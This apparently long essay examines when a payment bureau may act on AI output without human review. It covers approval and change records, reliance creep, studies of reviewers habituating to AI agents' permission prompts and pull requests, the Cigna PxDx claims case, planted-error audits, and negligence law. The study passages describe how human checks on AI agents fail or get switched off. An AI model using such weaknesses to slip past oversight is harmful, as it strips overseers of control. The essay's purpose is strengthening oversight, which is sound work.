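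Exceptions that add review can be made quickly. Ruth Halloran may put a client's invoices back under review on her own authority, because the worst likely result is some wasted time. An exception that lets more payments through without review needs approval from both approvers and an end date. If staff keep recording the same exception, the rule is probably wrong and the approvers should change it.

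### Who should approve it

The owner runs the arrangement day to day. She makes sure staff know the limits, arranges the monthly sample and acts on the results. COSO says each generative AI tool should have a named owner with authority to make changes, but its own sample inventory entry, for extracting invoice data, lists the owner as "AP Ops", a department. A clerk reading that entry wouldn't know whom to call when the payments look wrong. If the named owner leaves, the deputy can take over, but the approvers should confirm a permanent successor.

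Ruth Halloran shouldn't be the only approver because her department saves the cost of the reviews, while clients bear the additional losses. Even if she is honest, she may find the evidence more convincing than someone with nothing to gain would. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies identify a similar conflict at banks, where the people who develop a model and those who validate it may have different incentives. They still call for effective challenge by people independent enough to be objective.

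At the bureau, each approver answers a different question. The finance director decides whether the bureau and its clients can accept the expected losses, including those in a bad month. The head of risk decides whether the tests support the stated error rate. To stay independent, the head of risk shouldn't have run those tests or have a bonus that depends on processing costs. With separate questions, each approver is less likely to assume the other has read the evidence. Adding more signatures would make that assumption more likely.

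RICS's use of a single named surveyor is reasonable for one output, such as a lease summary the surveyor has studied. A threshold that releases thousands of payments a month deserves a second opinion, because a mistake in setting it affects all of them.

Less serious uses can have a simpler approval process. Under the State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Procedure* (2026), an agency puts a proposed use through its own approval process, then sends it to the state's central technology office. Higher-risk uses also need approval from the State Chief Information Officer. The bureau might let the payments manager and one colleague from another team approve a tool that sorts incoming mail, and require the directors' approval only for tools that move money.

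A small bureau with no head of risk could pay an outside accountant to examine the test evidence, but a director should still sign, because the accountant can't decide how much loss the bureau is willing to accept. The vendor's test results can be part of the evidence, but the vendor shouldn't approve its own product.

Clients should know about the record, since they bear the losses first, but they don't approve it. Before a firm uses AI with a material impact, the RICS standard requires it to tell clients in writing when it will use the AI and for what purpose. The terms of engagement must also explain how clients can opt out, if that is possible. The bureau could give clients the same information and record those who opt out under "excluded cases".

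### Recording changes

Suppose the bureau finds in February 2027 that it usually recovers half of a wrong payment. Once the larger invoices have passed their own test, the approvers raise the invoice limit from $1,143 to $2,286. If someone types the new figure over the old one, an auditor who looks at the record in March will think an unreviewed $2,000 payment in January was within the rules, when it was over the limit at the time.

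The bureau should therefore create version 3 and leave version 2 unchanged except for adding the date and time it ended. In the new version, the bureau should record what changed, why, who approved the change and when it takes effect. Because the payment software stores a version number with every invoice, the auditor can match the January payment to the limit that applied that day.

The header of Oregon's AI policy, for example, gives the policy's effective date, the date of its last review and the memo it replaced, and has a space for the State Chief Information Officer's signature. The state's rules for public-facing systems also require a dated log of notable changes to models, data, prompts and controls.

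Small corrections also need a new version, because one person can see a misplaced decimal point in a limit as a typing error and another can see it as a change of policy. In an emergency, the owner should stop unreviewed payments first and write the entry by the end of the day. A late entry should give both the date of the event and the date of writing. People who can change the payment software's settings shouldn't be able to edit or delete old versions of the record. Otherwise, one person could raise the limit and make it look as though the approvers had agreed.

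## Checking that staff keep to the threshold

Staff might not follow a signed reliance record. Clerks at the bureau might pay invoices without the required review, or reviewers might open every invoice they should but approve incorrect invoices along with correct ones. The bureau has to check for each failure separately, because a payment log can show that a review was missed but not that it was done badly.

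### Reliance creep

Reliance creep is the gradual, unrecorded growth in how much staff act on AI output without checking it. It can begin with an exception that looks sensible. Suppose 300 invoices above the $1,143 limit are waiting on the last day of the month, and a supervisor tells the clerks to pay the ones from familiar suppliers. Nothing goes wrong, so they do the same the next month, and by summer nobody remembers that these invoices needed a reviewer. Forvis Mazars describes the same pattern, in which teams check carefully at first, then shorten their reviews as the outputs prove useful and pressure to handle more work grows. The firm warns that a written policy may give little protection if nobody monitors whether staff are exceeding it.

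Staff can also remove a review step by changing a setting. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, often ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of the company's agent had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. These users were free to change their settings, but an employer whose policy required staff to approve each command would have found that many no longer did.

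Some of this may be a reasonable change in how people supervise. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, full automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among experienced ones, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Watching and interrupting can work for code that a developer can restore, but it works badly for payments because the money has gone before anyone can step in.

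The bureau can detect creep past the threshold by comparing its payment log with the reliance record. Because the payment software records who reviewed each invoice, a query can cover all 10,000 payments rather than a sample. The query should list every payment made without review that exceeded a limit, followed a recent change of bank details or belonged to another excluded class. It should also compare times, since a review entered after the payment came too late. The list should be empty. If it isn't, the bureau needs it to correct the breaches, even though it could later become evidence against the bureau.

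The threshold can gradually loosen even when the list is empty. If the share of invoices paid without review rises from 80% to 87%, someone may be moving suppliers into the routine class, so the bureau should check who made each change. It should also get its list of payments from the bank rather than the payment software, which won't have logged payments made outside it. For the clerk who asks a chatbot about new bank details, the equivalent check is to match every changed account number to a recorded review.

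Many people who supervise AI agents don't have the logs for such a comparison. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, only 20% reported logging or auditing what the agents did (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

### Reviewers who stop catching errors

A reviewer who has approved 500 correct invoices in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little scrutiny, can therefore grow as a system proves reliable.

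Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from AI agents. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

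If the agents' code improved, the reviewers were right to approve more of it, but Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality. They think habituation fits the data better, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code needs fewer comments, so an improvement in the code could also explain this pattern.

An experiment with planted errors avoids this problem because the right answer is known. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, put a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose in a practice environment, and developers protecting their own systems might do better. Anthropic also published the result to promote an automated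 check that replaces these prompts. Even so, if the bureau's reviewers caught 13.6% of errors instead of 70%, 138 of the 160 wrong payments among its risky invoices would go out each month instead of 48.

People can also explicitly approve an action without having thought about whether they want it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. It compared approving each action, leaving approval to an automated reviewer and writing policies in advance. The policies people wrote blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their own interviews and survey of software practitioners that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. For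 the same reason, the bureau shouldn't exempt a supplier from review just because reviewers have always approved its invoices.

Reminding reviewers of the risks may not help much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after an adjustment for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were not significantly less likely than others to often approve some of its actions without close review (61% against 67%). A reviewer at the bureau could likewise check invoice totals carefully but approve changes of bank details without a close look.

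Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, less often approved four risky types of action without a close look. This is only a correlation in self-reported data, but the bureau could easily try the same idea by showing reviewers a supplier's old and new account numbers side by side.

### Withholding doubtful answers

Selective prediction might reduce automation bias, since people can't follow a wrong answer that the system has withheld. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real patients. The condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient may have any combination of them.

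The clinicians decided the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of an AI model's predictions and 134 to see only some. In place of each withheld prediction, the second group saw a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. To imitate an imperfect filter, they also withheld some correct ones, about 11% of the total withheld. The results below cover only the decisions the filter picked out, on which the model was usually wrong.

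| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated when unnecessary | Untreated when treatment was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| All predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Doubtful predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy and brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level. But clinicians still missed 42% of the treatments patients needed, about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions and significantly more than when they worked without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although each of them had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison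 as exploratory, and the group that had used them also included more physicians.

The model in this study predicted diagnoses from X-rays and patient data, so a language model might affect people differently. Still, the result casts doubt on the common assumption in selective prediction that people judge deferred cases as well as they would without AI. The bureau should measure its catch rate separately for invoices that arrive without a recommendation, since reviewers may take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

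### The Cigna claims case

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. A system called PxDx compared each test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged mismatches. Former employees said the doctors then signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

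Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement saying that PxDx speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments, that the review takes place after treatment, and that PxDx is not powered by AI or an algorithm. The dispute is about whether a doctor's signature on the software's output counted as a review, regardless of what the software is called.

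ProPublica found that medical directors at Cigna received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Such data can expose reviews done in name only or encourage them, depending on how managers use it. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports a similar complaint about the company's ordinary reviews. Debby Day, then a Cigna medical director, was catching errors such as the wrong body part or the wrong disease, and said her managers told her to work faster. According to an extract republished by PNHP, a US doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance.

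Complaints were also a poor guide to errors. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. One person appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test and won only after an outside doctor reviewed the case seven months later.

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, as Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. He allowed claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to proceed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the judge rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could make that decision "so long as a medical director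 pushes the button". He was deciding whether the plaintiffs had alleged enough to continue, not whether their allegations were true.

The parties to the case were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the California plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent a class of 3 million people. Under the proposed timetable, Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request and the plaintiffs have until 15 March to reply. Neither side has yet won on whether the denials were lawful.

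### Time per review

The bureau should log when a reviewer opens an invoice, which supporting documents they open, and when they decide. If comparing an invoice with the order and the account number on file takes at least 40 seconds, a reviewer who approved it in three seconds didn't make that comparison. A reviewer's average approval time can hide such cases, so the bureau should look at the fastest tenth of each reviewer's approvals.

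A long review may still be a poor one. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time from a request's submission to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments fell, perhaps because requests were waiting longer in a queue. The bureau therefore has to measure the time spent on the invoice itself. It also shouldn't set a target for that time, since a maximum pressures careful reviewers and a minimum encourages people to leave invoices open while they do something else.

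### What a 0.5% rejection rate can reveal

Suppose reviewers reject ten of the month's 2,000 risky invoices, or 0.5%. If they stop only wrong payments, the rejection rate equals the system's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' catch rate. Very different combinations give the same answer:

| System's error rate | Reviewers' catch rate | Invoices rejected | Wrong payments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
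| 0.5% | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 0.71% | 70% | 10 | 4 |
| 2% | 25% | 10 | 30 |
| 8% | 6.25% | 10 | 150 |

A 0.5% rejection rate, like a high agreement rate, therefore doesn't show whether the bureau's system is excellent or its reviewers are inattentive. If all ten rejections were right, the system made at least ten errors. Each mistaken rejection lowers that minimum by one.

The rate is more useful when the bureau knows what to expect. If the system gets 8% of invoices wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those errors, they should reject about 112 invoices a month. A fall to ten is far too large to be chance, so either the system has improved or the reviewers have got worse, and the bureau needs another check to find out which. Rates for individual reviewers need a few hundred cases to be reliable, because someone who has handled only 20 invoices has a 32% chance of rejecting none, even when working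 normally.

The same uncertainty applies to coding agents. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This might mean that people pay more attention to plans, or that plans are more often wrong. Only the planted commands showed how much the testers were missing.

### Planted errors and second reviews

To measure the catch rate directly, the bureau can copy real invoices, put an error in each copy and mix the copies into the month's work. The errors should resemble real ones, such as a changed account number, a duplicate bill or a total that doesn't match the order. The software must block payment of every copy, whatever the reviewer decides. Reviewers should know that the bureau plants errors but not where, and managers should use the results to improve the review rather than to blame individuals.

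Planting 30 errors a month costs $120 in reviewers' time. If reviewers catch 21, the measured rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 83%. If they catch 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%. Combining three months of smaller batches, with a separate count for each type of error, is better than planting 100 in one month. Planting 100 at once would raise the error rate the bureau's reviewers see from 8% to about 12% and might make them more alert than usual.

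A second review finds kinds of mistakes that the planted errors don't include. Each month, another person takes a random sample of 200 risky invoices that reviewers approved and decides them again, without seeing the first decision or the system's recommendation. A thorough second reviewer should find about five wrong payments in the sample if the first reviewers catch 70% of errors, and 14 or 15 if they catch only 10%.

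Yu and colleagues also suggest checking long runs of approvals, rotating reviewers and showing people how their own approval rates have changed. At the bureau's normal rates, there is only a 0.3% chance that reviewers will reject none of any given 100 risky invoices, so a run of 100 approvals is worth checking. They didn't test whether any of these measures helps reviewers catch more problems.

### Events that should reopen the threshold

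The bureau's record already requires unreviewed payments to stop if the model changes or the monthly sample contains four or more errors. The bureau should also reconsider the threshold after other events, and it needs a way to notice each one.

| Event | How the bureau would notice | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its instructions change | A new version number, or different answers when staff rerun old invoices | Stop unreviewed payments and repeat the tests |
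| New types of invoice arrive | A layout, currency or client industry that the test sample didn't include | Review that type until it passes its own test |
| Errors rise | Four or more in the monthly sample of 200, or more corrections on suppliers' statements | Stop unreviewed payments and look for the cause |
| Workload changes | More invoices per reviewer, a growing queue or staff departures | Measure the catch rate again, then add reviewers or delay payments |
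| The catch rate falls | Fewer planted errors caught over three months | Change the review, and recalculate every limit that assumed 70% |

The bureau can detect an unannounced model update by keeping 200 old invoices with known answers and running them through the system every week. A sudden change in the recommendations is a reason to investigate, even if the version number is the same.

Managers can easily overlook a change in workload because nothing about the AI system has changed. If one of four reviewers leaves, the other three each go from 500 risky invoices a month to 667. The bureau might then be tempted to clear the queue by sending more invoices through without review, which is how reliance creep begins. Software teams already face this pressure. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce.

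### Whether monitoring becomes another formality

These checks may just move the problem from reviewers to managers. If reviewers stop paying attention after 50 prompts, a manager who gets the same reassuring report every month may stop reading it. Staff also learn what managers measure. A reviewer who needs a higher rejection rate can reject invoices over trivial details, and one who learns to recognise the planted invoices can catch all of them while missing real errors.

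The bureau can make these checks depend less on anyone's attention. Software can compare the payment log with the written rule every day and can block any payment that lacks a required review. Planted errors have known answers, so a manager can't read a low catch rate as a good one. The manager could still make the errors too easy to catch, so the head of risk should choose them. The bureau can also decide in advance to stop unreviewed payments if nobody has entered the month's results by a set date, so that skipping the check has the same effect as failing it.

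The objection is stronger against second reviews, because they depend on the same kind of human attention as the first. The catch rate may also stay low even after the bureau has reduced the workload, rotated reviewers and redesigned the screen. More monitoring would then only confirm what the bureau already knows. At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing the 2,000 risky invoices would cost $8,000 a month and prevent about $8,700 in losses, but another $55,300 would still go out in wrong payments. If the catch rate stays that low, the bureau should rely mainly on calls to suppliers or approval by clients.

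## How negligence law judges reliance on AI output

Suppose an established supplier accidentally sends the bureau the same $900 invoice twice, under different invoice numbers. The system recommends "pay" both times, nobody reviews either payment, and the supplier goes out of business before anyone notices. The client sues the bureau for the $900. Both sides agree that the second payment was a mistake, but they dispute whether a reasonable bureau, knowing what this one knew or should have known at the time, would have let it go out without review.

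### Contracts and purely financial loss

The client would probably sue for breach of contract as well as negligence. In England, a contract for business services normally includes an implied promise to use reasonable care and skill, so both claims often depend on whether the bureau did so. The bureau may also have promised more. If it agreed that a person would approve every payment, it broke the contract by paying the invoice unreviewed, however reliable the system was.

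People without a contract have a much weaker claim for lost money. If the system wrongly holds an invoice and the supplier can't pay its wages, the supplier's loss is purely financial. English and American courts generally allow negligence claims for such losses only in limited circumstances, such as when the defendant took on a responsibility to the claimant. Because of this restriction, which doesn't apply to a patient with a physical injury, the risk of a lawsuit gives the bureau little reason to protect suppliers.

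### Bolam and Bolitho

English courts judge professionals largely by what other competent professionals do. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. The hospital had not given him a muscle relaxant or restrained him, and doctors disagreed about whether either precaution was wise. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital, and courts have since applied the test to other professions.

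In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added the requirement that the professional opinion must also withstand logical analysis, as Vandercruyssen and Drawbell explain in *The evolving standard*. Judges seldom reject expert opinion on this ground, but they can.

A payment bureau may not count as a profession, but a court would still want evidence of how competent bureaus work. The bureau's expert might say that responsible firms pay small routine invoices without review, and the client's expert might disagree. Under *Bolam*, that disagreement alone wouldn't win the case for the client. Under *Bolitho*, the judge could still reject the practice if it made no sense. An industry habit of paying any invoice with a confidence score above 95%, whatever the sum and without testing the scores, would be hard to defend. An expert may struggle to find any responsible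 body of opinion about a practice that only a few firms have tried.

Professional guidance helps fill that gap. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell write that falling short of guidance may suggest a breach, but following it doesn't guarantee a defence. For example, a surveyor who samples properly can cite the RICS exception for high-volume outputs. A surveyor who checks five outputs a year could cite it too, but would have trouble giving a logical reason for checking so few.

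### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement, drafted by six barristers, sets out the Taskforce's view of how existing law applies to AI harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not cover data protection or the use of AI by public authorities, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* The Taskforce concluded that English law needs no new liability regime for AI.

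The statement does not bind any court, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes its disclaimer that it "is not intended to be legal advice". Judges may still find it persuasive. The Taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the Taskforce says English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

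For professionals, the Taskforce keeps the ordinary standard of reasonable care and skill, which it describes as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific" (quoted in Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). It also identifies six failings that could make a professional's use of AI negligent. The table pairs each one with a question that a court might ask the bureau.

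| Failing | What the Taskforce expects | A question for the bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | Investigate a system before using it for clients, especially if it is new or its provider is untested | Did anyone ask the vendor how the system detects duplicate invoices? |
| Understanding | Know enough to explain, at least in broad terms, how the system works | Could the payments manager explain what a "pay" recommendation takes into account? |
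| Testing | Check that the system suits the task | Did the test invoices include duplicates with different numbers? |
| Transparency | Be open with clients about the use of AI | Did the client know that some payments would go out unreviewed? |
| Confidentiality | Keep clients' confidential information out of insecure systems | Did a clerk paste the client's records into a public chatbot? |
| Oversight | Oversee the outputs and deal with the risk of errors and bias | Did anyone sample the payments and act on the errors? |

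A professional can't avoid liability just by telling the client they used AI. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the Taskforce's example of a lawyer who uses AI to assess a client's chances of winning. Failing to tell the client about the AI would probably be a breach of duty, but disclosing it wouldn't excuse a careless assessment.

Oversight is the hardest requirement to apply to a reliance threshold. Legal Futures quotes the Taskforce as saying that a professional who fails to oversee a system's outputs "is likely to be found negligent". A&O Shearman's *AI liability* takes this to mean putting a human in the loop. According to Mandagere, the failure can range from not reviewing a particular output before giving it to a client to not addressing the risk of errors in the system. If oversight means reviewing every output, the bureau is careless to use its threshold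 at all, but if it means managing the risk of errors, monthly samples, payment limits and stop conditions could be enough.

The second reading fits high-volume work better, since the Taskforce says the standard varies with the task and RICS already accepts sampling. But it may not suit every profession. In the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* in August 2026, Vos said that nobody should use AI's work in the legal process without human checking. A solicitor who files unchecked court documents because the error rate is low would find it hard to justify this to a judge who shares that view.

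### When failing to use AI is careless

The Taskforce thinks a professional could also be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have. Mills & Reeve lists the Taskforce's three examples: a radiologist who doesn't use an affordable and highly effective system for finding tumours, an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud across a very large number of similar transactions, and a solicitor who doesn't advise a client to consider using AI to review large volumes of documents.

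The auditor's position is closest to the bureau's. If software could reliably spot duplicates among 10,000 invoices, the client might argue that relying on human reviewers alone was careless. But nobody in the three examples has to act on AI output without review. The radiologist could use the system and still examine every scan. A firm that feels pressure to adopt AI can use it as an additional check without reducing human review.

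There may be good reasons not to use an AI tool, including cost, confidentiality, unreliability and the client's instructions. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell, writing about the Taskforce's draft, advise professionals to think these reasons through when they make the decision, because a general objection to AI made afterwards will be less convincing.

### Employers and their staff

Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. This doesn't extend to the AI system, because the system is not a legal person and so can't commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable.

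If a bureau clerk carelessly pays a $5,000 invoice that should have gone to a reviewer, the client can sue the bureau for the clerk's mistake. But the rules allowed the clerk to pay the duplicate $900 invoice, so the clerk probably wasn't careless. The client would instead have to show that the bureau was careless in setting the threshold. That claim would concern the tests, the limits and the managers who approved them.

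### Duties that bind without carelessness

A hospital may be liable for harm from a faulty AI system even if its staff took every reasonable step. Hospitals owe patients a non-delegable duty, which means they remain responsible for a patient's care when they hand part of it to someone else. In the Taskforce's example, an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool can't avoid liability to a patient by blaming the developer, but it can ask the developer to contribute to the damages.

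The outcome is less clear if the developer was careful too. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) traces the modern rule to *Woodland v Essex County Council*, a 2013 Supreme Court case, and describes it as liability for a contractor's negligence. Suppose careful testing had shown that a diagnostic system would miss one tumour in 500, everyone reasonably accepted that rate, and the system then missed one. Under that description of the rule, the patient might have no claim, because nobody was negligent.

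Non-delegable duties are rare. Employers have a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work, and Bishop and Richards-Gaskin say such duties may also arise in prisons, care homes and schools. The bureau is unlikely to owe its clients a non-delegable duty, though it could take on a similar duty by contract.

### Whether a review would have prevented the loss

Even if the bureau was careless, the client must show on the balance of probabilities that the carelessness caused the loss. Usually this means showing that the loss would not have happened but for the breach. If the breach was paying without review, the court has to decide whether a reviewer would have noticed the duplicate.

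Suppose the bureau's reviewers catch 70% of errors overall but only 30% of duplicates with different invoice numbers. Based on the 70% figure, a reviewer would probably have caught the mistake, so the client would be entitled to the full $900, not 70% of it. Based on the 30% figure, a reviewer would probably have missed it, so the client would get nothing. The 30% figure is better evidence because it covers the relevant type of error, although a judge would also look at the invoice itself.

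But the bureau can't avoid liability just by proving that its own reviewers are poor. In *Bolitho*, a doctor failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, who then suffered brain damage. She said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. The House of Lords considered both what she would have done and whether that would have been acceptable. The family lost because responsible doctors could also have decided against the tube. If every competent reviewer would have compared the two invoices, the bureau would lose this argument even with a 30% catch rate.

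The inner workings of AI systems can make causation hard to prove. They matter less in a claim about missing review, because the client doesn't have to explain why the system recommended payment. Mills & Reeve report that, where the explanation does matter, the Taskforce expects experts to run experiments, such as changing the inputs and comparing the results. A court may also treat the claimant's evidence more generously if the defendant's breach left a gap in it.

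English law sometimes relaxes the "but for" test. The Taskforce gives the example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a harmful level. A court can hold each responsible for materially contributing to the damage. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, the House of Lords went further. Science couldn't identify which employer's asbestos had caused the workers' mesothelioma, a cancer, so the court accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman note that courts haven't extended this approach beyond personal injury, so it is unlikely to help the bureau's client.

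### When the claimant is also at fault

A court can reduce damages if the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the loss, which English law calls contributory negligence. Mishcon de Reya describe the Taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI system's route despite knowing that the route is hazardous and that a safer one exists. A&O Shearman say the defence is more likely to apply in business where a user ignores the supplier's warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear.

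A court might reduce the $900 if the bureau's client received a monthly list of payments and ignored two identical sums to the same supplier while it could still have recovered the money. The bureau faces the same risk if it sues its vendor. A vendor that had warned users to check for duplicates would argue that the bureau caused part of the loss.

### Ayinde and Elden

In his foreword to the statement, Vos wrote that few AI liability cases have reached the courts. English courts have dealt directly with unchecked AI output in two decisions, but did not decide in either one whether anyone should pay damages for relying on it.

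The High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) concerned lawyers who had cited cases that didn't exist. The barrister in *Ayinde* denied using generative AI, and nobody proved otherwise. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied, without checking it, on research that his client had done partly with AI. Burges Salmon explain that the claim in *Al-Haroun* was for damages over a financing agreement, but the High Court was considering the lawyers' conduct. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error*, the court referred the solicitor to his regulator and found that the threshold for contempt proceedings had not been met.

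According to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), the court also said that people who run legal practices must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI. This suggests that when someone fails to check an output, judges may also ask what the organisation had done to prevent that.

Stephenson Harwood quote the court's view that free tools such as ChatGPT "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". Fourteen months later, Vos said he used language models every day and found their work generally remarkable, though he always checked it. A court's description of what AI can do goes out of date quickly, so an organisation should defend its threshold with evidence about the system it was using at the time.

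*Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026) is a First-tier Tribunal decision in a tax appeal. In January 2025 HMRC, the UK tax authority, asked the tribunal to strike out the appeal because Elden had repeatedly failed to follow the tribunal's directions. Ross Martin's *Accountants misuse of AI in FTT case* reports that in September 2025 HMRC also raised concerns about inaccurate case summaries and other AI-generated material in the written argument for his appeal. Elden said he had relied entirely on his accountants, who did not admit using AI until they had seen the draft judgment.

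The tribunal let the appeal continue, although it called the use of AI "professionally incompetent", according to CMS's *First-Tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) Appeal* (2026). Vandercruyssen and Drawbell quote the tribunal's statement that the human who relies on AI "bears the responsibility for the accuracy". A client suing over unchecked output would probably cite that sentence. But the tribunal was not deciding a negligence claim, and responsibility for the accuracy of a court document doesn't make every business liable for every error its software makes.

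*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is closer to the bureau's situation. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812 after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't consider what error rate a careful airline could accept.

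### Reasonable care and custom in the United States

American negligence law also requires reasonable care, though the details vary by state, as Lawfare explains. The Justice Speakers Institute lists several ways an organisation using AI could fall short, including choosing an unsuitable system, failing to train staff on its limits and relying on it for high-stakes decisions despite known problems with accuracy. By these standards, the bureau would be in a weak position if its monthly samples had already shown that duplicates were being overlooked.

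Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radio receivers missed warnings of a storm and lost their coal barges off the New Jersey coast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable. He wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

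An American court could find every payment bureau in the country careless if they all stopped checking for duplicates. An English judge could reach the same result under *Bolitho*, but would initially defer more to a responsible body of professional opinion. American courts have traditionally deferred to custom in medical cases too, although courts in many states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done.

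### The Hand formula and the break-even rule

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand proposed that the owner's duty depended on three things: the burden of taking a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). As JOLT Digest explains, a party is negligent under this formula if it fails to take a precaution when

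B < P × L

The bureau's break-even rule also compares the cost of a precaution with an expected loss, but it multiplies that loss by the share of errors that reviewers catch. This changes the result for the $900 invoice. With an error rate of 0.5% and reviewers who catch 70% of errors, a $4 review would prevent an expected loss of only $3.15. Without the catch rate, P × L is $4.50, and the bureau would seem careless for skipping the review.

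Economists who study law usually apply Hand's formula by counting only the loss that the precaution would prevent. On that reading, the formula and the bureau's rule give the same result for this review. They can still lead to different conclusions about the bureau's conduct because a claimant may propose any reasonable precaution, not just the one the bureau considered.

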